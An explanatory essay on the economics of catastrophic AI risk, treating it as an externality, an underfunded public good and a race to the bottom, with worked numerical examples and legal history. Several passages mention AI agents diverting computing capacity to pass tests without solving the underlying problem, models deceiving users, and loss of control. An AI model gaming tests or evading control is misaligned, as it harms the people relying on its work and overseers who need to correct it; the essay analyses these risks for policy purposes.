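# AI Risk as an Externality, a Public-Goods Problem and a Race to the Bottom

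## Externalities, public goods and races: the economic ideas

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence does harm so large that no company could pay for it, up to human extinction. Many writers explain this risk in economic terms. They argue that frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) have reasons to take more risk than everyone else would want, even if nobody at those companies is careless or malicious. Versions of this explanation draw on three older ideas: the externality, the public good and the race to the bottom. Economists and lawyers developed these ideas in work on factory smoke, scientific knowledge and company charters.

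Incentives matter in this field partly because the law has left so much to the companies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legally required.

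### Costs that fall on someone else

Suppose a factory has four furnaces, and the owner lights the most profitable one first. Smoke from each furnace does $5,000 of damage a year to the people who live nearby.

| Furnace | Extra profit for the owner | Smoke damage to neighbours | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Second | $7,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Third | $4,000 | $5,000 | −$1,000 |
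| Fourth | $1,000 | $5,000 | −$4,000 |

The owner runs all four furnaces, because even the fourth adds $1,000 to profits. Owner and neighbours together then come out $2,000 ahead, but they would come out $7,000 ahead with only two furnaces burning. The smoke is a negative externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. This can happen even if the owner wishes the neighbours no harm, because the neighbours' $5,000 cost is not in the accounts the owner uses to decide.

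The classic treatment is by the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He distinguished the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, from its social net product, which counts everyone's gains and losses. Investors look only at the private figure. The two come apart when one person, while doing paid work for another, also does third parties a service or a "disservice" and nobody can enforce payment for it. In such cases, Pigou argued, self-interest no longer makes national income as large as it could be, and some government interference may increase it. (The word "externality" came later. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, credits it to the economist Francis Bator, in the late 1950s.)

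A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to others. Here it would be $5,000 per furnace. The owner's gains would fall to $5,000, $2,000, −$1,000 and −$4,000, so the owner would shut the last two furnaces without being ordered to. The tax office has to know how much damage the smoke does, but not how much profit the owner makes. Carbon taxes apply the same principle.

Liability has the same effect through the courts. If the neighbours can sue for $5,000 per furnace, an owner who expects to pay will again stop at two. But that expectation depends on the neighbours being able to show whose smoke did the damage, and on the owner having enough money to pay the judgment.

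A government can also set direct rules instead of a price. It can cap the number of furnaces, require equipment that prevents smoke, or keep factories out of residential districts. To choose the right cap, it would have to know both the profits and the damage in the table. But a rule is easier to check, and it still works when nobody can put a dollar figure on the harm.

The economist Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, criticised how his colleagues chose among these remedies. He argued that such harm is reciprocal, because the smoke hurts the neighbours but stopping it hurts the owner, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. He showed that the parties could achieve this themselves if bargaining cost nothing.

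His example was a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farm. Increasing the herd from two steers to three destroys another $3 of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he pays $3 in damages for the third steer. If it does not, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to do without that steer, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. The third steer costs him $3 either way, and he keeps it only if it earns more than that. Similarly, the factory's neighbours could offer up to $5,000 to have a furnace shut, which is enough to persuade the owner to shut the fourth and the third but not the second. If the neighbours instead had a legal right to clean air, the owner could afford to buy their permission for only two furnaces.

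George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. Of its dozens of versions, Medema defends one in which rational parties who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient outcome however the law first assigns the rights. The stronger claim, that they will reach the *same* outcome whoever starts with the rights, also requires, roughly, that what people would pay or accept not depend on how rich they are. Neighbours who would refuse $5,000 to put up with smoke may not have $5,000 to offer for clean air, so whether the smoke continues can depend on who holds the right.

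Coase himself called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. The parties have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Where these steps cost more than the bargain is worth, no bargain happens, and rights stay as the law first allocated them. A single firm can avoid this problem by owning all the affected activities, so that a manager's decision replaces the bargain. Where smoke affects a vast number of people in many trades, Coase thought even this might be impossible, and he named direct government regulation as an alternative, though he did not assume it would be cheap or wise.

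### Benefits that nobody can charge for

Pigou's own smoke example concerns the money a firm spends on *preventing* smoke. Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I* quotes his explanation that smoke in large towns "inflicts a heavy uncharged loss on the community". An owner who fits a filter benefits the whole town but cannot charge the town for it, so owners fit too few filters.

A public good is an extreme case of such a favour. One person's use of it leaves no less for others (economists call it non-rival), and no one can shut others out of it (it is non-excludable). A loaf of bread has neither property. A film in a half-empty cinema is non-rival, but the cinema can turn people away at the door. It is hard to keep boats away from fish in the open sea, but each catch leaves fewer fish for others. Few things have both properties in full. Published knowledge comes close, since anyone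 can read about a method, and using it leaves no less for others.

The trouble with public goods is free riding, which means benefiting from what others pay for without contributing. Suppose ten factories could each put $3,000 into shared research on cleaner furnaces, and every $3,000 spent saves each factory $1,000. If all ten contribute, each saves $10,000 for its $3,000. But a factory's own contribution saves it only $1,000, so it does $2,000 better by keeping its money, whether or not the others pay. If all of them reason this way, the research never happens, and each factory misses a net gain of $7,000.

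One known remedy is for the government to pay for the research from taxes. Another is a patent, which makes the knowledge excludable so that the inventor can charge for it, but also keeps some people from using an idea that would cost nothing to share.

The philosopher Garrett Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, distinguishes free riding by failing to contribute resources from free riding by failing to hold back, and limiting pollution is his example of holding back. So clean air is a public good, and a factory that keeps polluting while others cut down is free riding on their restraint. Pollution can illustrate either an externality or a public-goods problem, depending on whether one starts from the dirty air or the clean air.

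### Two games that look alike

Economists use game theory when each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Its basic tool is a table of payoffs. In the two tables below, companies A and B each choose to be careful or to hurry. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

**A prisoner's dilemma**

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
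| **A hurries** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by hurrying. So A should hurry in both cases, and B, who faces the same numbers, should too. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. (The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom can get a lighter sentence by testifying against the other.)

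The bottom right cell is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. This one is the only equilibrium here, and both companies would happily leave it if they could do so together. Russell Hardin wrote in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* that free riding has the same structure, with many players instead of two.

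Now change one number. Let the prize for hurrying while the other company is careful drop from 5 to 2.

**A coordination problem**

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A hurries** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B hurries, A still does better by hurrying. But if B is careful, A now gets 3 by being careful and only 2 by hurrying. This is a coordination problem, in which each party wants to show restraint if it expects the others to do so. It has two Nash equilibria, one with both companies careful and one with both hurrying, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the companies will reach.

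A's best choice in this game depends on what A expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability A gives to B being careful. Being careful is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and hurrying is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Being careful is the better choice when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for being careful and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, for hurrying. The second figure is larger at every value of *p*, so A does better by hurrying however much it trusts B.

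The two games therefore need different solutions. In the coordination problem, A needs good grounds to believe that B will be careful. A visible commitment or a reliable inspection could provide them, and after that neither company has any reason to cheat. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, A gains by hurrying even if it is certain that B will be careful, so the payoffs have to change. A fine of more than 2 for hurrying would be enough. An outsider who sees both companies hurrying can't tell from that alone which game they are in, because it can happen in both.

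### The race to the bottom

The idea of a race to the bottom comes from an American argument about company law. A US company can take its charter from one state and operate in another, and the state that grants the charter collects fees and sets many of the rules.

Justice Louis Brandeis described how states loosened their corporate laws to compete for charters in his dissent in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores. For much of the nineteenth century, states limited the size and activities of companies. New York capped the capital of business corporations at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890. New Jersey offered easier terms, and companies moved their charters there. New York loosened its law in 1890, but this was not enough. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New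 Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have gone to New Jersey. By 1904 the seven largest trusts all had New Jersey charters.

Brandeis argued that the big industrial states gave up their limits because companies could escape them by incorporating elsewhere, not because the states had come to think the limits were wrong. If a company did so, a strict state would lose both the revenue and the control. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," he wrote. That sentence is the closest the passage comes to "race to the bottom", a phrase people often credit to him. The phrase owes more to William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In a 1974 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, he accused Delaware, by then the favourite home of large companies, of leading a "race for the bottom".

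Legal scholars still disagree about whether Cary was right. Some think competition between states has produced better company law, some see a race to the middle, and some doubt that the states compete much at all. The phrase "race to the bottom" is now also used for wages, taxes and environmental rules. In general it means competition in which each party lowers its standards because the others do or might. Either payoff table can produce such a race. A state might cut its standards because it gains by undercutting the others whatever they do, or only because it expects them to cut theirs.

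### Three claims about AI

Writers on AI risk often run together three claims that rest on these ideas, and each could be true without the others.

The claim that *the danger falls on others* is about externalities, and it does not depend on competition. A factory with no competitors still pollutes its neighbours' air. If the claim is true of AI, a lone developer under no time pressure would still take too much risk.

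The claim that safety is underfunded is about public goods, in this case research that anyone could use once someone has paid for it. Safety could be underfunded even if every developer had to pay in full for the damage it did. Similarly, ten factories that fully compensate their neighbours for pollution may still each wait for another to invent a cleaner furnace.

The third claim, that *rivalry speeds everyone up*, can hold even when no one outside the race is at risk. Two factory owners might skip boiler inspections to get ahead of each other, even if an explosion would kill only the owner who skipped them. Each would be taking a risk with his own life that he would not take if the other slowed down.

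These economic ideas entered writing on AI and human extinction at different times. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described reductions in the risk of extinction as a global public good, in an essay that covered many dangers besides AI. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a formal model of teams racing to build AI first, and in 2018 OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safer rival. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applied the public-good idea specifically to AI, drawing on experience with climate change, nuclear safety and global health. The idea of AI risk as an externality is harder to date because no single work introduced it. It appears most often in proposals for liability and taxes.

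## The view that AI risk is a cost developers impose on others

On this view, a company that trains a more capable AI model is like the factory owner with four furnaces. It decides how fast to go and how much to spend on precautions, and most of the people a disaster would hurt have no say. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil calls this the core policy problem of frontier AI. Training and deploying these models creates risks that the developers do not bear, such as the risk that a model helps terrorists build a bioweapon, so the companies "lack sufficiently strong incentives to mitigate the catastrophic risks posed by their systems".

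In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that the price of an OpenAI product leaves out the risk to people who aren't party to the sale. He wants each developer to take as much care as it would if it owned the whole world and bore the entire loss.

Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, list the same problem among the market failures that make AI risk hard to manage. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and much of the potential harm from AI would fall on third parties. In their example, which is far from catastrophic in scale, someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, and the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the product.

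Some economists say much the same about the largest risks. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, sees "huge externalities to the actions taken by the A.I. labs". An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, blamed underinvestment in safety on "privatized profits but socialized harms". (This was one person's comment, not a finding of the study.)

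### The argument in numbers

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can release its next model some months early by skipping part of its testing. The early release is worth $20 billion to the developer, but it adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. That sum is roughly the world's annual output. It also equals the cost of ten million deaths at $10 million each, a typical figure US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

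The expected harm is 0.001 × $100 trillion, or $100 billion, which is five times the $20 billion gain. But the developer cannot lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is 0.001 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion. The expected net result is a gain of $19.5 billion for the developer and a loss of $80 billion for everyone combined, including the developer.

The developer would go ahead at much higher risks too. It breaks even when the added probability reaches 4 percentage points, since 4% of $500 billion is $20 billion. The expected harm would then be $4 trillion. For society as a whole, the early release stops being worthwhile at 0.02 percentage points. The limits differ by a factor of 200 because the harm from the catastrophe is 200 times the developer's value.

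### Four premises

The argument assumes that the developer keeps the gains from moving quickly, that it can lose no more than it owns, that third parties bear the rest of the loss, and that they cannot bargain with the developer.

The developer keeps only part of the gain, because customers also benefit from getting better tools sooner. But the argument requires only that the developer's share be large enough to make rushing profitable, and the anonymous expert expected a company that could automate the whole economy to make trillions of dollars in profit. The $20 billion may also be more than society gains. If half of it comes from customers who would otherwise have bought a rival's model, the rival loses $10 billion, and only the other $10 billion is new.

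The limit on losses comes from limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Insurance raises the limit only a little. Weil told AXRP that current policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), however, found little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense, meaning too poor to pay what a court could award. This is a fair objection for most accidents, because a $500 billion company can pay for a $5 billion disaster in full, but it could not pay for a $100 trillion one. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, warns of a single failure on a scale that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". Weil would charge developers extra for near misses, since no court could collect after the catastrophe. The $0.5 billion also leaves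 out the risk to the lives of the developer's own managers and owners.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish harm to an AI's users from harm to everyone else. Users who know that a product may harm them will pay less for it, so the developer bears the harm to users through a lower price. It bears the harm to everyone else only to the extent that it is harmed too.

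The model has one developer and *N* households. Let *v* be what a licence is worth to its buyer, and let *h* be the small expected harm that one more licence does to each household. The expected harm to the developer is χ*h*, where χ is 0 if the developer is unaffected and 1 if it suffers as much as a single household. The developer counts only the harm to itself, so it sells whenever *v* is at least χ*h*. A planner who cared about everyone would also count the harm to the households, and would allow the sale only if *v* is at least (*N* + χ)*h*.

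If a licence is worth $50 and harms each of 100 million households by one millionth of a dollar, the total harm is $100. The planner would refuse the sale, but the developer counts at most one household's harm and sells. Guerreiro and his co-authors also assume that developers are more optimistic about risk than society is. This widens the gap between the planner's and the developer's decisions, but the gap exists even when everyone agrees on the risk. A race cannot be the cause, because the model has no rival developer.

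Firms that use AI can create the same gap. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology whose dangers society learns about over time. They find that gradual adoption is best, and that firms depart from that path when they do not count all the damage to society. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the point to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). As agents take on longer tasks, checking their work becomes expensive, and a firm may profit from not checking. Such firms, they write, "capture private gains while socializing systemic risk".

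The remaining option is bargaining. If bargaining cost nothing, as Coase's theorem assumes, the strangers in the example could pay the developer to finish its tests. They stand to lose $99.5 billion on average, and the developer would accept anything over $19.5 billion, less than $2.50 per person on Earth. But someone would have to collect the money from eight billion people, each of whom would do better by letting the others pay. Someone would also have to check that the developer waited, and the next developer could ask for the same payment. Boycotts do not solve the problem either. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a household can avoid the harm an AI does to its users by not buying it, but it cannot control the external harm, which depends on what other households buy.

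### When benefits change the answer

The example so far leaves out customers. The early release might be worth more to them than they pay for it, and this extra value belongs in the sum for everyone.

| Extra benefit to customers | Net result for the developer | Net result for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$19.5 billion | −$80 billion |
| $50 billion | +$19.5 billion | −$30 billion |
| $80 billion | +$19.5 billion | $0 |
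| $150 billion | +$19.5 billion | +$70 billion |

If customers gain more than $80 billion, the early release is good for the world, and the developer makes the right decision even though it ignored nearly all of the harm. The release is also good for the world if customers gain only $50 billion, as long as it adds less than 0.07 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

This settles whether to release the model early, but not how carefully to do it. Suppose another $1 billion of testing, with no delay, would halve the added risk. It would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, but only $0.25 billion of that harm would have fallen on the developer, so the developer would not pay for the testing. This is true in every row of the table, and it is the main reason large benefits do not defeat the externality argument.

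Weil gives a similar reply to people who worry that liability would slow innovation. If some kinds of AI bring wide public benefits, governments can subsidise those kinds. Letting developers pass their risks on to others is also a subsidy, but it goes to every developer, whether or not its AI brings such benefits. He allows an exception where making developers bear the risk would reduce public benefits by more than it reduced harm, and where there is no better way to reward those benefits.

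Investors who ignore the risk they impose on others do not always build too much AI, either. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert some computing capacity to tasks the owners never wanted, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. As agents divert more capacity, a loss that hits all firms at once becomes more likely. Each investor treats the probability of that loss as fixed because one firm hardly changes it. In a single-sector economy, investors may therefore build too much AI capacity.

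Pinter constructs a two-sector example in which developers build too little AI capacity in one sector. More AI capacity for making devices leaves software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises. Useful work then scores better against the software agents' objectives, and diversion falls across the economy. This is one numerical example, and the effect disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other. But it means that a regulator who charged every sector for its AI capacity could do harm in some of them.

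### Neighbours, foreigners and people not yet born

Strangers in the developer's own country have the most ways to defend themselves. They can sue after an accident and vote for a government that sets rules beforehand.

People outside a developer's home country have fewer ways to hold it accountable. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers in the United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and developers in China 24.2%. About four in five people live in neither country. They could sue in their own courts, but collecting from a foreign developer might require help from courts in the developer's home country. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts it is feasible. Otherwise these people depend on their governments to negotiate for them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*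 (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, which those governments could cite in negotiations.

A government, like a developer, can ignore harm that falls on others, so even a regulator that served its own residents perfectly might allow too much risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If the $100 billion of expected harm fell equally on everyone alive, a US government that counted only harm to its own residents would count $4 billion, and would approve a speed-up worth $20 billion to an American company. If the harm fell in proportion to income, the US share would be about $25 billion, and the same government would refuse.

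Future generations cannot sue, vote or pay. They include people who would be born into a damaged world and people who would never be born if humanity died out. Philosophers disagree about whether never existing is a loss to anyone.

Jones shows that the case for spending on safety does not depend on counting future people. In his basic calculation, he ignores them and assumes a 1% risk of extinction over a decade, half of which spending could in principle remove. He concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. When he adds a future population no larger than today's and counts a newborn's life as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the figure rises to 29.5%.

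Economists usually represent the interests of future people with an imaginary official. For instance, Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)* what a "benevolent social planner" would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. Real officials of this kind are rare and have little power. A 2015 Welsh law created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies but has no authority over AI companies.

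### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

Of these, accidents are the most like factory smoke, because nobody intends the harm and its likelihood depends on how careful the companies are. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where the law makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. But several organizations may share the responsibility. If a hospital hires a firm to connect a general-purpose model to its drug orders and patients die, the hospital and the firm may have been careless as well as the model's developer.

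Misuse involves a second wrongdoer, which raises the question of whether the developer should be held responsible for what that person chose to do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a bad actor who uses a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a developer might argue in court that a user who gets around the model's safeguards breaks the chain of causation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats AI as a platform technology like electricity. American law largely protects providers of such technologies from lawsuits over misuse, even though every computer crime is in principle a misuse of electricity. The paper would leave misuse of AI to statutes and regulation. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built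 a bioweapon with a modified version of one of its open-weight models.

The second wrongdoer matters less in economics than in law. A fine does not deter a terrorist who expects to die, and he could not pay for the damage anyway. If the developer could have prevented the attack at low cost, its failure to do so still imposes a cost on strangers. How much help the attacker could have found elsewhere matters more. Bengio and his co-authors note that some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Suppose that 0.08 of the 0.1 percentage points in the example would exist anyway, because a rival's model gives the same help. The early release then adds 0.02 points, or $20 billion of expected harm. The case against the release disappears even if customers gain nothing from it, though the rival can use the same reasoning.

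Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In the worst case, the developer is among the victims and nobody is left to sue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts its model, in which every competitor shares the danger, with the conventional externality, in which a third party bears all the harm. A shared harm is still partly an externality. A factory owner whose smoke also fills his own house counts the harm to his household but not to the rest of the town. Whether a developer's own share of the danger is enough to make it careful is a separate dispute.

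### What has to be true

The argument needs a probability of extinction that is not negligible, though very large stakes can hide this. If each life is valued at $10 million, the death of eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, so a $20 billion gain would not justify an added extinction risk of more than one in four million. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, and the same arithmetic would rule out almost any activity that someone could link to extinction. The argument is therefore persuasive only where there is some evidence that the added risk is larger than this.

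The argument concerns how much one company's decision adds to the risk from AI, which the usual evidence does not quite measure. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI as a whole was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Pinter asked several AI models for plausible values for his one-sector model, and their central answers implied that the shared risk adds little to diversion for now. He treats this exercise as exploratory, and his more adverse scenarios produced much larger losses.

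The developer must also be able to lower the probability. Jones's model puts the two conditions into one formula, although it concerns what society should spend and not what a company should. Spending on safety is worthwhile only if

effectiveness × years × value at risk > 1.

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. The value at risk is the expected loss of life from the removable risk, valued in years of GDP. Jones's basic figures are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. If the risk stays at 1% but spending is only a fifth as effective, the product is 0.6 and the best amount is again zero. About a third of his 10 million simulations also gave zero, though that share depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Even so,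 Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount "is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Weil accepts that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. But a developer that cannot make its model safe can still delay releasing it, for instance by six months, until better tools for inspecting it exist. The delay reduces the danger to everyone else only if no rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

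## The view that safety research is an underfunded public good

A developer that delays its model until better safety tools exist is counting on somebody to invent them, and on the public-goods view too few people will. A method that shows whether a model is deceiving its users would help every developer and protect billions of people who never paid for it, so whoever funded it would get back only a small part of its value.

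Bostrom made this argument about extinction risks in general in *Existential Risk* (2013). He argued that anyone who makes humanity safer, even a large nation, captures little of the value. He thought even a world government, which could tax everyone alive, would have too little reason to prevent extinction, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot pay. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, likewise warned that individual nations would underinvest in preventing such disasters.

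AI scientists took up the phrase in September 2024 at a Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The participants included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the participants asked governments to cooperate on safety even while competing on capability. They also proposed global funds for safety research that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

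People use the phrase to mean different things. Later that September, 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”* presented it as a pact about AI itself. Blomquist and colleagues, who compared several such statements in March 2025, read it as being about scientific knowledge of AI. They found that other groups had applied the idea to safety protocols, the ability to govern AI, and the infrastructure poorer countries need to develop it. Their own economic argument is that everyone benefits from safety, while the company that pays for it bears the costs.

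In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh drew the same contrast between the private gains from spending on capability and the mostly social gains from spending on safety. He therefore expects markets to produce too many inventions that increase capability and too few that improve safety, like too many rifles and too few gun safes.

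### How much research is enough

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should buy. It should keep spending until the summed marginal benefits equal the marginal cost:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC.

Here MB₁ is what one more unit of the good is worth to the first person, and MC is what that unit costs. The benefits are added because everyone uses the same unit. Only one person eats a given loaf of bread, so the loaf needs only to be worth its price to the buyer.

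Suppose five developers could use the results of four safety projects, each costing $100 million. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Project | Worth to each developer | Worth to all five | Worth to the public | Worth to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 150 | 40 | 190 |
| B | 24 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| C | 16 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| D | 10 | 50 | 40 | 90 |

No single developer would pay for project A, because it would spend $100 million to gain $30 million. But the five together would gain $150 million, or $50 million after costs. If they acted as one company, they would fund A and B. Under Samuelson's condition, society should fund C too, since the public's $40 million also counts. So even an industry that solved its own free-rider problem would do too little research, because it would leave out the harm to outsiders that makes AI risk an externality.

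Even five companies may have trouble agreeing to fund project A. If they split the cost equally, each pays $20 million for something worth $30 million to it. But four companies would still come out ahead if they paid $25 million each, so every company would prefer to let the other four pay and get its $30 million benefit for free. A contract that binds nobody until all five have signed would remove that option, but it would also let any one of them hold up the project by demanding a better share.

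A very large developer might not need a contract. If project A were worth $110 million to one company, that company would pay for all of it and let the others benefit. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues apply his idea to countries, and suggest that a great power might improve everyone's safety while pursuing its own interests. This possibility weakens any claim that the market will produce *no* safety research. It gives much less reason to think the market will produce enough, because the large company wouldn't fund a project that cost more than it was worth to that company.

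### Which parts of safety are public goods?

A lower chance of catastrophe is fully a public good, because nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of human survival and one person's survival does not use up another's. The research that lowers this chance may not be a public good, because its owner can choose not to share it.

A published method for training a model to be honest comes close to a textbook public good, as published knowledge generally does. If the company that invents the method keeps it secret, it is still non-rival but becomes excludable, which makes it what economists call a club good. A secret safeguard can protect the public from its owner's models but not from those of rivals, who could have used it without the owner losing anything except a commercial advantage.

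Evaluation suites, the tests developers run to find dangerous abilities or bad behaviour in their models, are harder to classify. The software is easy to copy, but a test loses value once its questions end up in training data, because a model may then pass by having seen the answers. One developer's carelessness can therefore spoil a public test for the others. Keeping the questions private protects the test but makes it excludable.

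Safety researchers' time is a private good, since a researcher who spends the week at one company cannot spend it at another. The same is true of computing power, and Blomquist and colleagues note that research funding is also rival and excludable. More money can therefore fail to produce more safety research if it only moves the same people between employers.

These differences affect how much safety research the market leaves undone. A company that stops its own chatbot from insulting customers keeps most of the benefit, but one that works out how to control systems much more capable than today's would help all its rivals, perhaps years before it had any such system to sell. If the public-goods argument is right, general, long-term research like this should be the most neglected.

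### Best efforts and weakest links

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the supply of a public good is not always the sum of individual contributions. He imagined an island where each landowner builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest dike, so building the others higher achieves nothing. He contrasted this with a city's defences against a single missile, where one successful interception protects everyone. Scott Barrett later sorted global problems in a similar way. The climate depends on the *sum* of everyone's emissions. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single *best effort*, and eradicating smallpox depended on the *weakest link*, the last country where the disease survived.

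Blomquist and colleagues find all three kinds in AI safety. They classify shared standards as a joint effort that needs broad participation, basic monitoring in every country as a weakest-link problem, and advances such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as candidates for a single best shot. Distinguishing between discovering a safety method and adopting it clears up much of the confusion about whether AI safety "needs everyone".

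Discovery is a best-effort good. A hundred teams that each get halfway to a reliable method have not produced one, but once a single team succeeds, the rest can copy it. Backing several teams still makes success more likely. If each team has an independent 20% chance, five teams give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. But one rich funder could pay for all five. Free riding on the result afterwards does no harm, since every developer that copies the method makes the world safer.

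Adoption looks much more like the island's dikes, at least if one badly controlled model could cause a catastrophe. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing one and a fifth has a 10% chance. If these chances are independent, the total risk is 13.5%. Eliminating the risk from the four careful developers would lower the total to 10%, while halving the fifth developer's risk would lower it to 8.7%. Bostrom similarly contrasted asteroid defense, which any state with a space industry could provide, with an agreement to give up a dangerous technology, which a single state could undo by defecting.

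The comparison with dikes would fail if careful developers' AI systems could detect and stop a dangerous system. The outcome would then depend more on the best defence than on the worst developer. It would be unwise to count on this without evidence that defence has the advantage, but it is the main reason adoption might be easier than it looks.

Hirshleifer found that free riding tends to do less damage to weakest-link goods than to best-effort goods. A landowner who lets his dike fall below the others floods himself too, whereas each of the many gunners defending a city can leave the shot to someone else. This is less reassuring for AI than it seems, because the careless developer in the example ignores nearly all the harm to strangers, even though it risks its own business and its managers' lives. It may also disagree with others about the danger.

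Even when a safety method is published for free, using it may take extra computing power or delay a release by months. Public money can therefore solve most of the problem of discovering such methods while leaving much of the problem of getting them adopted.

### When the same research makes AI more capable

Some safety research also helps developers build more powerful AI. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system using people's judgments about which of two behaviours was better. Part of their aim was safety, because it is hard to write down exactly what people want. OpenAI later used the technique to help turn raw language models into ChatGPT.

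Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement the "safety-capability paradox". They think some safety work is fairly easy to separate from capability, such as shutdown mechanisms, access controls, incident plans and tools that detect harmful content. Other work is hard to separate, including much alignment research (making AI systems act as people intend) and anything that makes a model more reliable. Better interpretability (the ability to see how a model reaches its answers) could help inspectors find hidden dangers and also help engineers build stronger models.

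This weakens the public-goods argument in two ways. If safety work also makes a better product, companies have a reason to pay for it, so it may not be underfunded. And the spillovers that justify a subsidy may be partly harmful. Suppose project C in the table would also speed up dangerous capabilities enough to add $30 million of expected harm. Its total value to society would fall from $120 million to $90 million, so it would no longer be worth its $100 million cost.

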